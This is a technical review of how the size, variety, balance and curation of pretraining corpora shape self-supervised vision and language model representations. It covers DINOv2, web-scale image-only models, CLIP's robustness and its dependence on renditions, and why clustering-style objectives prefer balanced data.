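# How the Size, Diversity and Curation of Pretraining Data Shape Learned Representations

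## Corpora, representations and how their link is measured

Self-supervised learning methods train neural networks on raw images, video or text without human-written labels. The network is given part of an item and predicts something about the rest. Most large vision and language models start with a phase of this training, called pretraining, and what a model learns in this phase carries over to whatever engineers later build on it.

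When no labels mark what matters in the data, what a model learns about the world depends heavily on its corpus, the collection of items it trains on. Corpora now range from head-camera recordings of three small children to billions of images from the web. Engineers study the corpus's effect because they want better models from less data. Psychologists study it because it bears on how much a child could learn from experience alone. More recently, safety researchers have begun to study it too, because a developer who controls the corpus may be able to keep some knowledge or behaviour out of a model.

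### Three training objectives

Joint-embedding methods give two views of one image similar representations while keeping different images apart or spread out. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a family of vision models at Meta largely in this way. Their procedure cuts two crops from an image, such as a dog's head and the wider beach scene, and feeds one to a "student" network and the other to a "teacher". Each network outputs scores over a long list of learned prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher. The loss, −Σ p_t log p_s, pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is a slowly moving average of past versions of the student, so training needs no human-supplied labels. The two networks could minimise this loss by giving every image the same output, so the procedure includes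 extra steps to prevent this, and a further term in the loss spreads the vectors of different images apart.

Masked reconstruction hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. The input is the beach photograph with many of its small square patches blanked out, and the output is the colour of each missing pixel. The best-known version is the masked autoencoder (MAE). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the successor to DINOv2, relates it to BERT, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. The boundary with joint embedding is blurred, because DINOv2 also hides patches from the student but trains it to predict the teacher's output for those patches rather than their pixels.

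Language models are mostly trained to predict the next word. Given "the dog ran into the", the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which in practice consists of word fragments. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) used this objective in *The BabyView dataset* to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on transcripts of the speech around young children.

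### Representations, biases and probes

A network trained to match crops of the same image is useful for its representation, the vector of internal activations it produces for an input, rather than for the matching itself. The largest DINOv2 model represents an image as a vector of 1,536 numbers.

Training data never fully determine what a model should learn. If every mug in a corpus stands upright, the images fit both "mug" and "upright mug". A model's tendency to learn one such generalisation rather than the other is called an inductive bias, and it comes from the architecture and the training objective. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, deliberately built in such a bias. They cut a child's head-camera video into 288-second segments and trained a network to identify which segment a frame came from, a task that favours features lasting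 minutes over features that change from second to second. To measure what the architecture contributes without training, they also tested it with random weights. That contribution is usually small. In Long and colleagues' experiments, an untrained network scored 1.4% on a test where the same architecture scored 77.6% after training on ImageNet photographs.

That test was a probe, a simple classifier or nearest-neighbour test on frozen representations. A linear probe multiplies the representation vector by a matrix of weights, with one row per category, and picks the category with the highest score. Training on labelled examples changes only the matrix, not the network. High accuracy means that flat boundaries separate the categories in the representation. It does not show that the model uses the distinction, and the probe can miss information that flat boundaries cannot separate. The procedure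 also inflates scores somewhat, because Oquab and colleagues tried 52 combinations of learning rate and input features for each model and kept the best score on the validation set, a practice they describe as common.

A nearest-neighbour test gives an image the label of the labelled images whose vectors lie closest. It involves no fitting, so its result depends on the distances that pretraining produced. Its results can differ widely from those of a linear probe. In Oquab and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, an MAE model scored 76.6% with a linear probe and 49.4% with nearest neighbours, while a small model trained with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, scored 79.2% and 78.6%. The MAE vectors contain information about the categories, but other differences between images dominate the distances. The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two corpora. Siméoni and colleagues trained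 one model on raw Instagram images and another on a subset that they had balanced by clustering. The model trained on raw images scored higher with nearest neighbours (80.1% against 79.4%) and lower with a linear probe (84.8% against 85.4%), though gaps this small are weak evidence of a difference.

Zero-shot tests use no labelled examples. A model trained on images paired with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, can turn both an image and a sentence like "a photo of a dog" into vectors, and the test picks the category whose sentence is nearest to the image. This shows whether the representation lines up with language, but a failure may come from how the model handles text, and the test cannot be used on a model trained only on images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, name this as the main limitation of their image-only models. They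 instead connected the frozen vision model to the language model Llama-3 8B, trained the connection and the language model together, and tested the pair with questions about images. The scores therefore also reflect what the language model learned during this training. A simpler counterpart for language models is the Zorro benchmark, which presents two sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability, and guessing gives 50%.

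A probe measures performance only on its own task. When Fan and colleagues increased one model's training from 2 to 8 billion images, its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, but its score for outlining objects in scenes fell from 49.1 to 42.1. In video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same picture into both the training and test sets of a probe, and a crude method can succeed by matching them. Orhan and colleagues countered this by keeping only one labelled frame in ten and, on a second dataset of filmed toys, by testing on toys the probe had never seen.

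### The main corpora

The corpora in the table recur throughout the literature. The head-camera corpus SAYCam comes from Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *SAYCam*.

| Corpus | Size | Source | Degree of selection | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million training images | Photographs in 1,000 categories | High: people chose the categories and labelled the images | Oquab and colleagues |
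| LVD-142M | 142 million images | Public datasets, plus similar images from a pool of 1.2 billion on the web | High: software sought images close to existing datasets | Oquab and colleagues |
| MC-2B | 2 billion images | 15 snapshots of Common Crawl, a web archive, from 2021 to 2023 | Moderate: the MetaCLIP curation pipeline | Fan and colleagues |
| LVD-1689M | 1.69 billion images | About 17 billion images from public Instagram posts | High: clustering and sampling to even out visual concepts | Siméoni and colleagues |
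| SAYCam | Roughly 415 to 500 hours of video | Head cameras on three children aged 6 to 32 months | Low | Sullivan and colleagues |
| BabyView | 868 hours of video | Head cameras on children in 31 families, aged 5 months to 3 years | Low | Long and colleagues |
| Typical web text | Hundreds of billions of words and up | Mostly web pages | Varies with the developer's filters | Long and colleagues |
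| CHILDES (English) | About 29 million words, counting speaker labels | Human transcripts of talk between children and caregivers | Low | Long and colleagues |
| BabyView transcripts | About 1.3 million words | Automatic transcripts from 19 English-speaking families | Low | Long and colleagues |

Some of these entries are uncertain or ambiguous. Sullivan and colleagues give SAYCam's length as both "more than 415 hours" and "well over 500 hr", Orhan and colleagues' figures for the three children add up to 499 hours, and Long and colleagues list 476. The name LVD-1689M refers in one place to the balanced subset of Instagram images and in another to the full training mixture, which also contains ImageNet and other public datasets. BabyView is the largest naturalistic corpus of infants' head-camera video, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from such recordings,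 but the part that suits a given study can be much smaller. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analyzed what children see while they hear a word, had 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children.

SAYCam and BabyView are not representative samples of childhood, even though their footage is lightly selected. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists, and most recordings of one child were made between 7 and 10 in the morning. In 24 of the 31 BabyView families, at least one parent has a graduate degree, and the parents decided when to record and what to delete.

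### What a corpus's size leaves out

Amount is the number of distinct items in a corpus. Variety is the range of things they show, balance is how evenly the items spread over that range, and content is which particular things they show. A corpus can easily be large without being varied or balanced. Long and colleagues took about 16 million images from BabyView, more than ten times as many as ImageNet-1k has, but they sampled five frames a second, and the whole set shows the lives of 31 families. Home life is also unbalanced, since the same few objects appear at every meal while others, such as a pomegranate, appear rarely. Fan and colleagues examined the content of MC-2B with a small vision-language model, which found readable text in 50.3% of the images, and charts, tables or documents in 1.3%.

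Repetition depends on the training run as much as on the corpus. Examples seen are the items a model processes, counting repeats, and there can be a thousand or more times as many of them as unique items. The last column below comes from dividing the published figures.

| Model and corpus | Unique images | Examples seen | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE on ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 2.0 billion | About 1,600 |
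| DINOv2 on LVD-142M | 142 million | 1.9 billion | About 14 |
| Fan and colleagues' models on MC-2B | 2 billion | 2 to 8 billion | 1 to 4 |
| The same method on the charts and documents in MC-2B | About 26 million | 2 billion | About 77 |

MAE and DINOv2 differ greatly on the measure in the last column, though both saw about 2 billion examples. Repetition can also be uneven within one corpus, which an average doesn't show. In DINOv3's main training phase, a tenth of the batches contained only ImageNet-1k images. Over a million steps of 4,096 images, that amounts to about 320 passes through ImageNet-1k, while the model saw most of the Instagram images only a few times.

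### Why comparisons of corpora mislead

Long and colleagues trained one vision architecture with the DINOv2 method on several corpora and tested each model on ImageNet. With a linear probe, the model trained on ImageNet scored 77.6%, while the one trained on SAYCam, which records a child's view, scored 52.5%. Any of several differences could account for much of this gap: ImageNet covers far more kinds of object, frames them better and balances them, and the test photographs come from the same collection as its training set. The gap therefore doesn't establish that a child's view is poor training material. The same comparison lists LVD-142M at 84.5% on the linear probe and 82.1% on nearest neighbours, exactly the figures that Oquab and colleagues had published for a model they distilled, or trained to imitate a larger one. These results are probably not comparable with the others, which come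 from models trained from scratch.

Training budgets differ as well. Fan and colleagues found that models trained on MC-2B answered questions about images better than models trained on ImageNet-1k, by 2.6 points at 1 billion parameters and 5.3 points at 3 billion. Larger and more varied data may well be the reason, but the ImageNet models also trained on fewer examples, about 384 million over 300 passes through their corpus, compared with 2 billion for the MC-2B models. The wider gap at 3 billion parameters also shows that the value of a corpus depends on the size of the model trained on it.

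A subtler problem arises when researchers select a corpus to resemble the test. About 79% of LVD-142M consists of ImageNet images or web images chosen for their similarity to them (summed from the published composition). Oquab and colleagues built other parts starting from the training images of ADE20K and NYU Depth, which they also used for evaluation. They removed near-copies of the test images, but DINOv2 still trained on the kinds of images the tests use. Fan and colleagues raise this point when they compare their own models with DINOv2.

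Oquab and colleagues offer a partial check by training the same architecture for the same number of steps on LVD-142M and on 142 million images drawn at random from the uncurated source.

| Test (linear probe) | Random web images | LVD-142M | ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, categories | 83.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018, species | 68.0 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Places205, kinds of scene | 67.2 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
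| ADE20K, outlines of objects | 48.5 | 47.7 | 46.6 |

The selected corpus, LVD-142M, scores 14 points higher than the random images on iNaturalist but barely higher on Places205, although neither dataset was used in the selection. On ADE20K, which was used, the random images score slightly higher. Resemblance to the test data therefore doesn't fully explain the results. However, iNaturalist is not a completely neutral test, because LVD-142M contains all of ImageNet-22k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and training on ImageNet-22k alone gives an iNaturalist score within about a point of LVD-142M's.

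A controlled comparison changes one property of the corpus and holds fixed the architecture, the objective, the image resolution, the number of examples seen and the probe. The first two columns of the table come close, since even the number of images is equal, but selection changed variety, balance and content together. The third column is less controlled because ImageNet-22k has only 14 million images, so equal steps meant ten times as many passes. Neither choice is neutral when corpora differ in size, because equal steps repeat the smaller corpus more often and equal passes train its model for less time.

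When two corpora differ in several ways, comparing them can still suggest which difference caused a result if the other differences would be expected to have the opposite effect. Fan and colleagues kept only the charts, tables and documents in MC-2B and again trained on 2 billion examples. The average score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, although the filtered corpus had 1.3% as many unique images and far more repetition. Both of these differences would be expected to lower the score, so the change in content probably caused the increase.

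Even then, the result applies only to the training objective used. When trained on the unfiltered MC-2B images, a masked autoencoder and a joint-embedding model, each with 2 billion parameters, had nearly the same average score over all question types (50.6 and 50.8), but the autoencoder scored higher on questions about charts (29.0 versus 23.3).

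## What more images, and different images, change

CLIP learned from captioned web images, while most image-only models learned from smaller, tidier collections. CLIP's advantage at answering questions about images could therefore have come from either the captions or the corpus. Fan and colleagues removed the difference in corpus by training both kinds of model on the same 2 billion images, MC-2B. Most of their image-only models, the Web-SSL family, use the DINOv2 method. The family ranges from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so it also shows how representations change with model size and amount of training when the corpus is fixed.

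### Larger models and longer training

The questions fall into four categories. General questions are about the content of everyday images, and knowledge questions draw on science diagrams and school or university subjects. Vision-centric questions depend on spatial detail, such as which of two objects is nearer to the camera. The fourth category covers text and charts. Each category score below is the average of the published scores on four benchmarks.

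| Model | Examples seen | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, 1B parameters | 2 billion | 71.1 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 55.6 | 49.0 |
| Image-only, 3B | 2 billion | 72.7 | 47.1 | 28.3 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Image-only, 7B | 1 billion | 73.4 | 46.5 | 26.7 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Image-only, 7B | 2 billion | 74.4 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 61.5 | 53.9 |
| Image-only, 7B | 4 billion | 74.7 | 48.2 | 35.6 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
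| Image-only, 7B | 8 billion | 74.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 55.2 |
| CLIP, 1B | 2 billion | 72.3 | 46.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| CLIP, 7B | 2 billion | 73.0 | 48.1 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 53.0 |

With 2 billion examples, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters added 8 points on text and charts and 6 on vision-centric questions, but only 3 on general questions and 2 on knowledge. CLIP gained almost nothing from the same increase in size. A change of a point or two in the knowledge scores means little, because one of the four benchmarks behind them, MathVista, varied between 12.3 and 18.9 across the image-only runs without any pattern.

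Captions helped most with reading text and charts. At 1 billion parameters, CLIP led the image-only model by 13 points on these tasks but was slightly behind on vision-centric questions. At 7 billion parameters, its lead in reading was down to 4 points, and Fan and colleagues report that the image-only model closes the gap at 8 billion examples. A model therefore seems able to learn to read from images alone, but it needs more parameters and more training than it would with captions.

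The run with 1 billion examples covered about half of MC-2B, and the runs with 4 and 8 billion went through the whole corpus two and four times. Between 2 and 8 billion examples, the score on text and charts rose by another 8 points with no new images. Over the same range, the vision-centric score fell by about 2 points, and the error of a linear probe that estimates distances in a photograph rose from 0.380 to 0.491. Together with the weaker results on outlining objects over the same runs, this suggests that longer training moved the representation towards text rather than improving it all round.

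Some of the difficulty with text comes from image resolution and has little to do with the corpus. These models processed images at 224 pixels a side, which is too small for fine print. After 20,000 further training steps at 518 pixels, the largest model's score on text and charts rose from 39.4 to 55.1, about twice the gain from quadrupling the examples.

### The flat results on ImageNet

When the same method was trained on ImageNet-1k, larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models with 1, 2, 3 and 5 billion parameters averaged 46.4, 46.0, 46.4 and 46.3 on the questions, while the average for models trained on MC-2B rose from 49.0 to 52.8 over the same range. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that large models need larger and more varied corpora.

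That may be right, but the ImageNet models also saw only about a fifth as many examples, and a large model trained only briefly might gain little from its size on any corpus. A set of MC-2B runs stopped at the same point, about 384 million examples, would settle this, but the shortest run Fan and colleagues report used 1 billion.

The ImageNet models also did worse at classifying ImageNet photographs, the task closest to their training data, so a mismatch in content can hardly explain the result. The more likely causes are too few distinct images for models of this size or too little training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

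Two earlier models allow a limited comparison at roughly equal amounts of training, because each saw about 2 billion examples. The original MAE, trained on ImageNet-1k, averaged 45.2 on the questions, while the 1-billion-parameter MAE that Fan and colleagues trained on MC-2B averaged 49.2. ImageNet therefore still looks like the weaker corpus, although the original MAE is also the smaller model.

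DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images about 14 times each and averaged 49.3 at 224 pixels, while the Web-SSL model of the same size was trained on 2 billion images once each and averaged 49.0. Fourteen times as many distinct images did not raise the average, but they did change the scores by category, with DINOv2 3 points higher on vision-centric questions and 2 points lower on text and charts. At this model size and training budget, the benefit of further distinct images seems to run out somewhere between 1.3 million and 142 million, at least when the 142 million are selected as carefully as Oquab and colleagues selected theirs.

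### A corpus chosen for its text

Fan and colleagues filtered images in two ways. The light filter kept every image with readable text, and the heavy filter kept only charts, tables and documents. For both filters, a small vision-language model called SmolVLM2 answered yes-or-no questions about the images. The models in the table all have 2 billion parameters and saw 2 billion examples.

| Training images | Passes | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
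|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MC-2B | 1 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| Images with text (50.3%) | About 2 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Charts, tables, documents (1.3%) | About 77 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| All of MC-2B with captions (CLIP) | 1 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 | 53.0 |

With the heavy filter, the image-only model scored 4 points higher than CLIP on text and charts. Most of its gain came on benchmarks whose images resemble those the filter kept. Its score rose from 23.3 to 47.5 on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and from 19 to 32 on DocVQA, which asks about documents. On TextVQA, where the text appears in ordinary photographs, it rose only from 49.2 to 52.8.

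Perhaps more surprisingly, the model lost little elsewhere. Trained on almost nothing but charts and documents, it dropped 2.1 points on general questions and 0.2 on vision-centric ones. Some of this resilience probably comes from the language model, which had been trained on questions about ordinary images. Model size matters too. At 1 billion parameters, the same filter lowered scores by 4.6 points on general questions and 4.4 on vision-centric ones, so the average barely rose (49.4, against 49.0 without a filter).

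The light filter raises the reported score on knowledge questions from 47.1 to 51.7, but nearly all of that gain comes from MathVista and may be a copying error. The reported MathVista score rises from 15.9 to 31.4, which is well above any other model's and identical to the same model's ChartQA score. Although the image-only models were trained without captions, language still entered the experiment indirectly, because a model trained on language chose their images.

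### More images on a fixed budget

*On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning* (Hammoud, Das and colleagues, 2024) separates the number of images from the amount of training. It defines a budget C = N × E, where N is the number of unique images and E is the number of passes over them, and measures diversity as D = N/C, which equals 1/E. D therefore reflects only how many unique images are used within a budget, not how much they differ from one another.

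Extra images helped when they came from the same source as the test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, each model was trained on 50 million examples, either as 10,000 passes through a tenth of the images or as 1,000 passes through all of them. With SimCLR, a joint-embedding method, linear-probe accuracy was 38.0% for the tenth and 58.6% for the full set. The other six methods also improved with the full set.

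Hammoud and colleagues doubled a set of 65,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories in several ways, again without increasing the budget. Adding web images of the same categories worked almost as well as adding more ImageNet images of them, within 0.2 points for SimCLR. Adding images of other categories lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about a point from 72.3%, whether the images came from ImageNet, the web or an image generator.

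Their largest comparison trained models on ImageNet and on YFCC100M, a collection of 98 million Flickr images, for 98 million examples each, which meant one pass through YFCC100M and about 77 through ImageNet. The distances in the table are FID scores, which compare the statistics of a neural network's representations of two image collections. A lower score means the collections are more alike. The accuracies are for SimCLR with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

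| Test (linear probe) | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on YFCC100M | Distance to ImageNet | Distance to YFCC100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.5 | 57.3 | 0 | 48.1 |
| Cars | 46.4 | 37.2 | 143.4 | 174.3 |
| Flowers | 84.6 | 76.6 | 192.9 | 214.8 |
| Pets | 79.5 | 58.9 | 88.9 | 145.8 |
| Places | 48.8 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 38.9 |
| Food | 68.0 | 62.1 | 114.9 | 154.5 |

Pretraining on the corpus closer to the test data gave better results on all six tests. That corpus was ImageNet for five of them and YFCC100M for Places. The Places result did not hold when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet, as YFCC100M then tied with ImageNet under one training method and scored half a point lower under the other. Six tests are also few, and ImageNet differs from Flickr photographs in how people selected and framed the images as well as in what the images show.

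This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, whose web-trained models beat their ImageNet-trained ones even on ImageNet. The number of examples seen in training probably explains much of the difference. Hammoud and colleagues used 98 million, about a twentieth of Fan and colleagues' 2 billion, and at that scale repetition made little difference. A model trained on half of ImageNet, seeing each image twice as often, scored only 0.8 points lower than one trained on all of it. New images add little while a model can still learn from the old ones. With a longer run or a larger model, the old images would stop being useful sooner.

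Hammoud and colleagues also showed that the effect of longer training can easily be mistaken for an effect of the data. A ResNet-50 trained with another method, MoCoV3, reached 65.9% on ImageNet after 98 million examples from the full set. It reached 69.8% after three times as many examples drawn from only about half the images. Comparing these results without accounting for the longer training would suggest that fewer images are better.

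### Where CLIP's robustness came from

A model can do well on photographs like those it trained on and fail on others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, stood out for performing consistently across different kinds of images. Models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs in the same categories, while CLIP lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

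They measured effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on other tests too. From a set of ImageNet-trained models they fitted a function β that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = (accuracy on the new test) − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

If ImageNet-trained models at 75% usually get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

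Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the corpus, its content, the captions during training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which matches each image to its own caption. Earlier work had already provided evidence against size, since training on a random part of a corpus lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained CLIP on the image-text pairs and an ordinary classifier on the same images with labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

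They then ran the reverse test, removing the captions from a corpus that does produce robust models. They took a network pretrained with SimCLR on 15 million YFCC images, without the text, and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted tests, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP on the same corpus. Changing the prompts made no real difference to robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet. The remaining explanation was the content of the corpus.

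Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness of models trained on web images to the greater diversity of those images. But their experiments swapped one corpus for another, and YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways. A web corpus might produce robust models because it is varied, or because it contains the kinds of image that the robustness tests use.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training images closely resemble the test images. LAION-400M, a public web corpus of captioned images, contained near-copies of 3.1% of the black-and-white drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on drawings with near-copies in LAION-400M and 35% on those least similar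 to anything in it.

"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tested whether CLIP's accuracy came from near-copies of the test images in its training data, LAION. It measured how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, then removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy fell only slightly, so near-copies could not be the main explanation. For a while, this seemed to support diversity as the explanation.

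However, the removal had left many other drawings in the corpus. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION corpus consisted of renditions, about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The corpus from the 2023 experiment still had at least 6.4%. A drawing of a horse can help a model with drawings in general even if it doesn't resemble any test drawing of a dog.

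CLIP models were trained from scratch, some on 57 million natural images and others on corpora of the same size that included renditions. They were tested on versions of the standard test sets with images of the wrong kind removed.

| Training corpus (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
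| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them. Putting back only the renditions restored all the lost accuracy, so their absence is enough to explain the loss, even though the strict filter had also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text. The proportion lost was about the same for corpora from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold at larger scales, which is plausible but untested for the billions of images in current CLIP corpora.

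Diversity still explains part of the robustness. On photographs with unusual viewpoints, unusual backgrounds or difficult objects, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on web photographs therefore prepares a model for other photographs better than training on ImageNet does. It prepares the model much less well for drawings, and the earlier robustness scores combined the two effects.

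### Texture and shape

Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural images from renditions mainly by texture. They classified an image as natural if it preserved fine surface detail, even if a computer rendered it, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The experiment therefore also bears on which visual cues a model learns from a corpus.

In photographs, a leopard's spots and outline nearly always appear together, and a model can identify the animal by either. A line drawing keeps the outline but omits the fur. The model trained only on natural images scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions, so much of what it relied on must be missing from drawings, most likely texture. This fits older findings, cited by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that vision models rely heavily on texture, whereas people easily recognize abstract drawings. A model with the same architecture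 and objective did far better on renditions when its corpus included drawings, and it lost less than a point on photographs. The corpus can therefore do a lot to offset any inductive bias towards texture in the network.

To measure whether a model prefers shape or texture, researchers need images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model that has learned both cues might still rely on texture, and ordinary drawings can't reveal this because they offer no competing texture. Drawings also differ from photographs in colour, background and line, so the gain from renditions may not come from better use of shape alone.

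Training on photographs helps a model somewhat with renditions such as drawings. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions raised that score more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

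## Why some training objectives need balanced data

iNaturalist 2018, a collection of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, has more than 100 photographs of some species and fewer than 20 of others. Researchers call such a distribution long-tailed, and most large collections gathered without selection have one. How much it harms a model depends partly on the training objective. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that many joint-embedding methods have an inductive bias towards features that divide the images into groups of roughly equal size. They call this bias a uniform prior.

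### From spreading to clustering

Many joint-embedding methods keep the network from giving every image the same output by adding a term to the loss that spreads the vectors out. Assran and colleagues show that several methods with such a term solve a version of k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into K groups. K-means minimises

Σ_k Σ_{x in X_k} ‖x − μ_k‖²,

where X_k is the set of points in group k, μ_k is their average, and ‖x − μ_k‖² is the squared distance between a point and that average. The algorithm works well when the groups are similar in size and spread. Otherwise the lowest total may come from splitting a large group and merging a small one.

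When classes are very unequal in size, k-means can split the common class and merge the rare one into part of it. Suppose a network places 100 photographs along a line: 49 sitting dogs at position 0, 49 running dogs at 2 and two otters at 6. K-means with two clusters minimizes the total squared distance between the points and their cluster averages. Grouping by animal gives a total of 98, because each dog is 1 away from the dogs' average. Grouping the otters with the running dogs gives only about 31, so k-means produces that grouping instead. With 50 otters and 50 dogs, half of them sitting and half running, at the same positions, grouping by animal gives 50 and the alternative about 267, so the classes stay intact. A network in training can also move the points, and it may then drop features that separate groups of very unequal size.

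VICReg, one of these methods, never computes any groups, so its link to k-means is less obvious. A simplified form of its loss is

L = α‖Cov(Z) − I‖²_F + (γ/N) Σ_{i,j} G_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖².

z_i is the vector for view i, Z contains all N vectors, and G_ij is 1 if views i and j come from the same image and 0 otherwise. The first term is the sum of squared differences between Cov(Z), the covariance matrix of the vectors, and the identity matrix I. Minimizing it spreads the vectors out, because it is smallest when every coordinate varies equally and no two vary together. The second term pulls the vectors for views of the same image together. The constants α and γ weight the two terms.

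The link comes from a standard identity. The squared distances from a group's points to their average add up to the squared distances between all ordered pairs of points, divided by twice the group's size. Pulling pairs together can therefore minimize the k-means objective without computing an average. The proof assumes that γ is much larger than α. But in their VICReg runs, Assran and colleagues gave equal weight to matching views and to keeping each coordinate's variance up, so the proof applies to those runs only loosely. The result extends to SimCLR under conditions taken from earlier work.

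In Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), the preference for equal groups is explicit. Like DINOv2, MSN compares each image with K learned prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities. Its loss is

(1/N) Σ_n H(p_n⁺, p_n) − λH(p̄),

where p_n and p_n⁺ are the probabilities for two views of image n. The cross-entropy H(p_n⁺, p_n) is low when both views get the same confident assignment. The vector p̄ is the average of p_n over the N images in a batch, and its entropy, H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k, is highest when all prototypes receive equal shares. The constant λ sets the strength of this term. In the example, grouping by animal gives shares of 0.98 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.10, while the other grouping gives 0.49 and 0.51 and an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum.

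### Batches with few classes

These methods compute the spreading term within each batch of images, so the theory predicts that the mix of classes in a batch should matter. To test this, Assran and colleagues trained models on ImageNet with batches drawn from either 960 of the 1,000 classes or only a few (8 for SimCLR and 2 for VICReg and MSN, though an appendix gives 10 for MSN). They also tested MAE and data2vec, which have no spreading term. The table gives linear-probe accuracy with the 960-class batches and the change, in points, with the few-class batches. The last two columns cover distance estimation on computer-generated scenes (Clevr) and street scenes (KITTI).

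| Method | ImageNet, varied batches | Change on ImageNet | Change on iNaturalist | Change on Clevr distance | Change on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.9 | −11.2 | −8.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| MSN | 77.1 | −17.7 | −15.1 | +1.9 | −1.6 |
| VICReg | 69.1 | −17.7 | −17.3 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| data2vec | 41.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| MAE | 65.9 | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The published caption defines these differences with the opposite sign, which would turn the losses into gains, but the paper's text and absolute scores confirm that they are losses.

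When a batch of 1,024 images contains only two classes, each class has about 500 images. To spread them out, the network needs features that vary within a class, such as pose or texture. Pictures generated from MSN's prototypes fit this account. They showed recognisable classes after training on varied batches, but mostly shapes, poses and textures after training on batches with few classes. Estimating distance depends less on recognising objects, which would explain why its scores barely changed.

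The data2vec model also has a joint-embedding architecture, but it avoids identical outputs through its design and careful tuning. Its score fell only slightly, which suggests that the spreading term, rather than joint embedding itself, causes the sensitivity. But its score was much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

Every image was equally likely to appear at each step under both schemes, so the corpus as a whole stayed balanced. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism but does not measure how much harm a long-tailed corpus does. Random batches from iNaturalist would be uneven, but they would still contain far more than two species.

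### A long-tailed prior

As a remedy, Assran and colleagues propose PMSN, which changes the target of MSN's extra term. It replaces −λH(p̄) with λD_KL(p̄ ‖ π), where D_KL measures how far p̄ is from a chosen distribution π. They set π_k proportional to 1/k^τ, so some prototypes are meant to receive more images than others. With τ = 0.25 and 8,142 prototypes, the largest target share is about 9.5 times the smallest.

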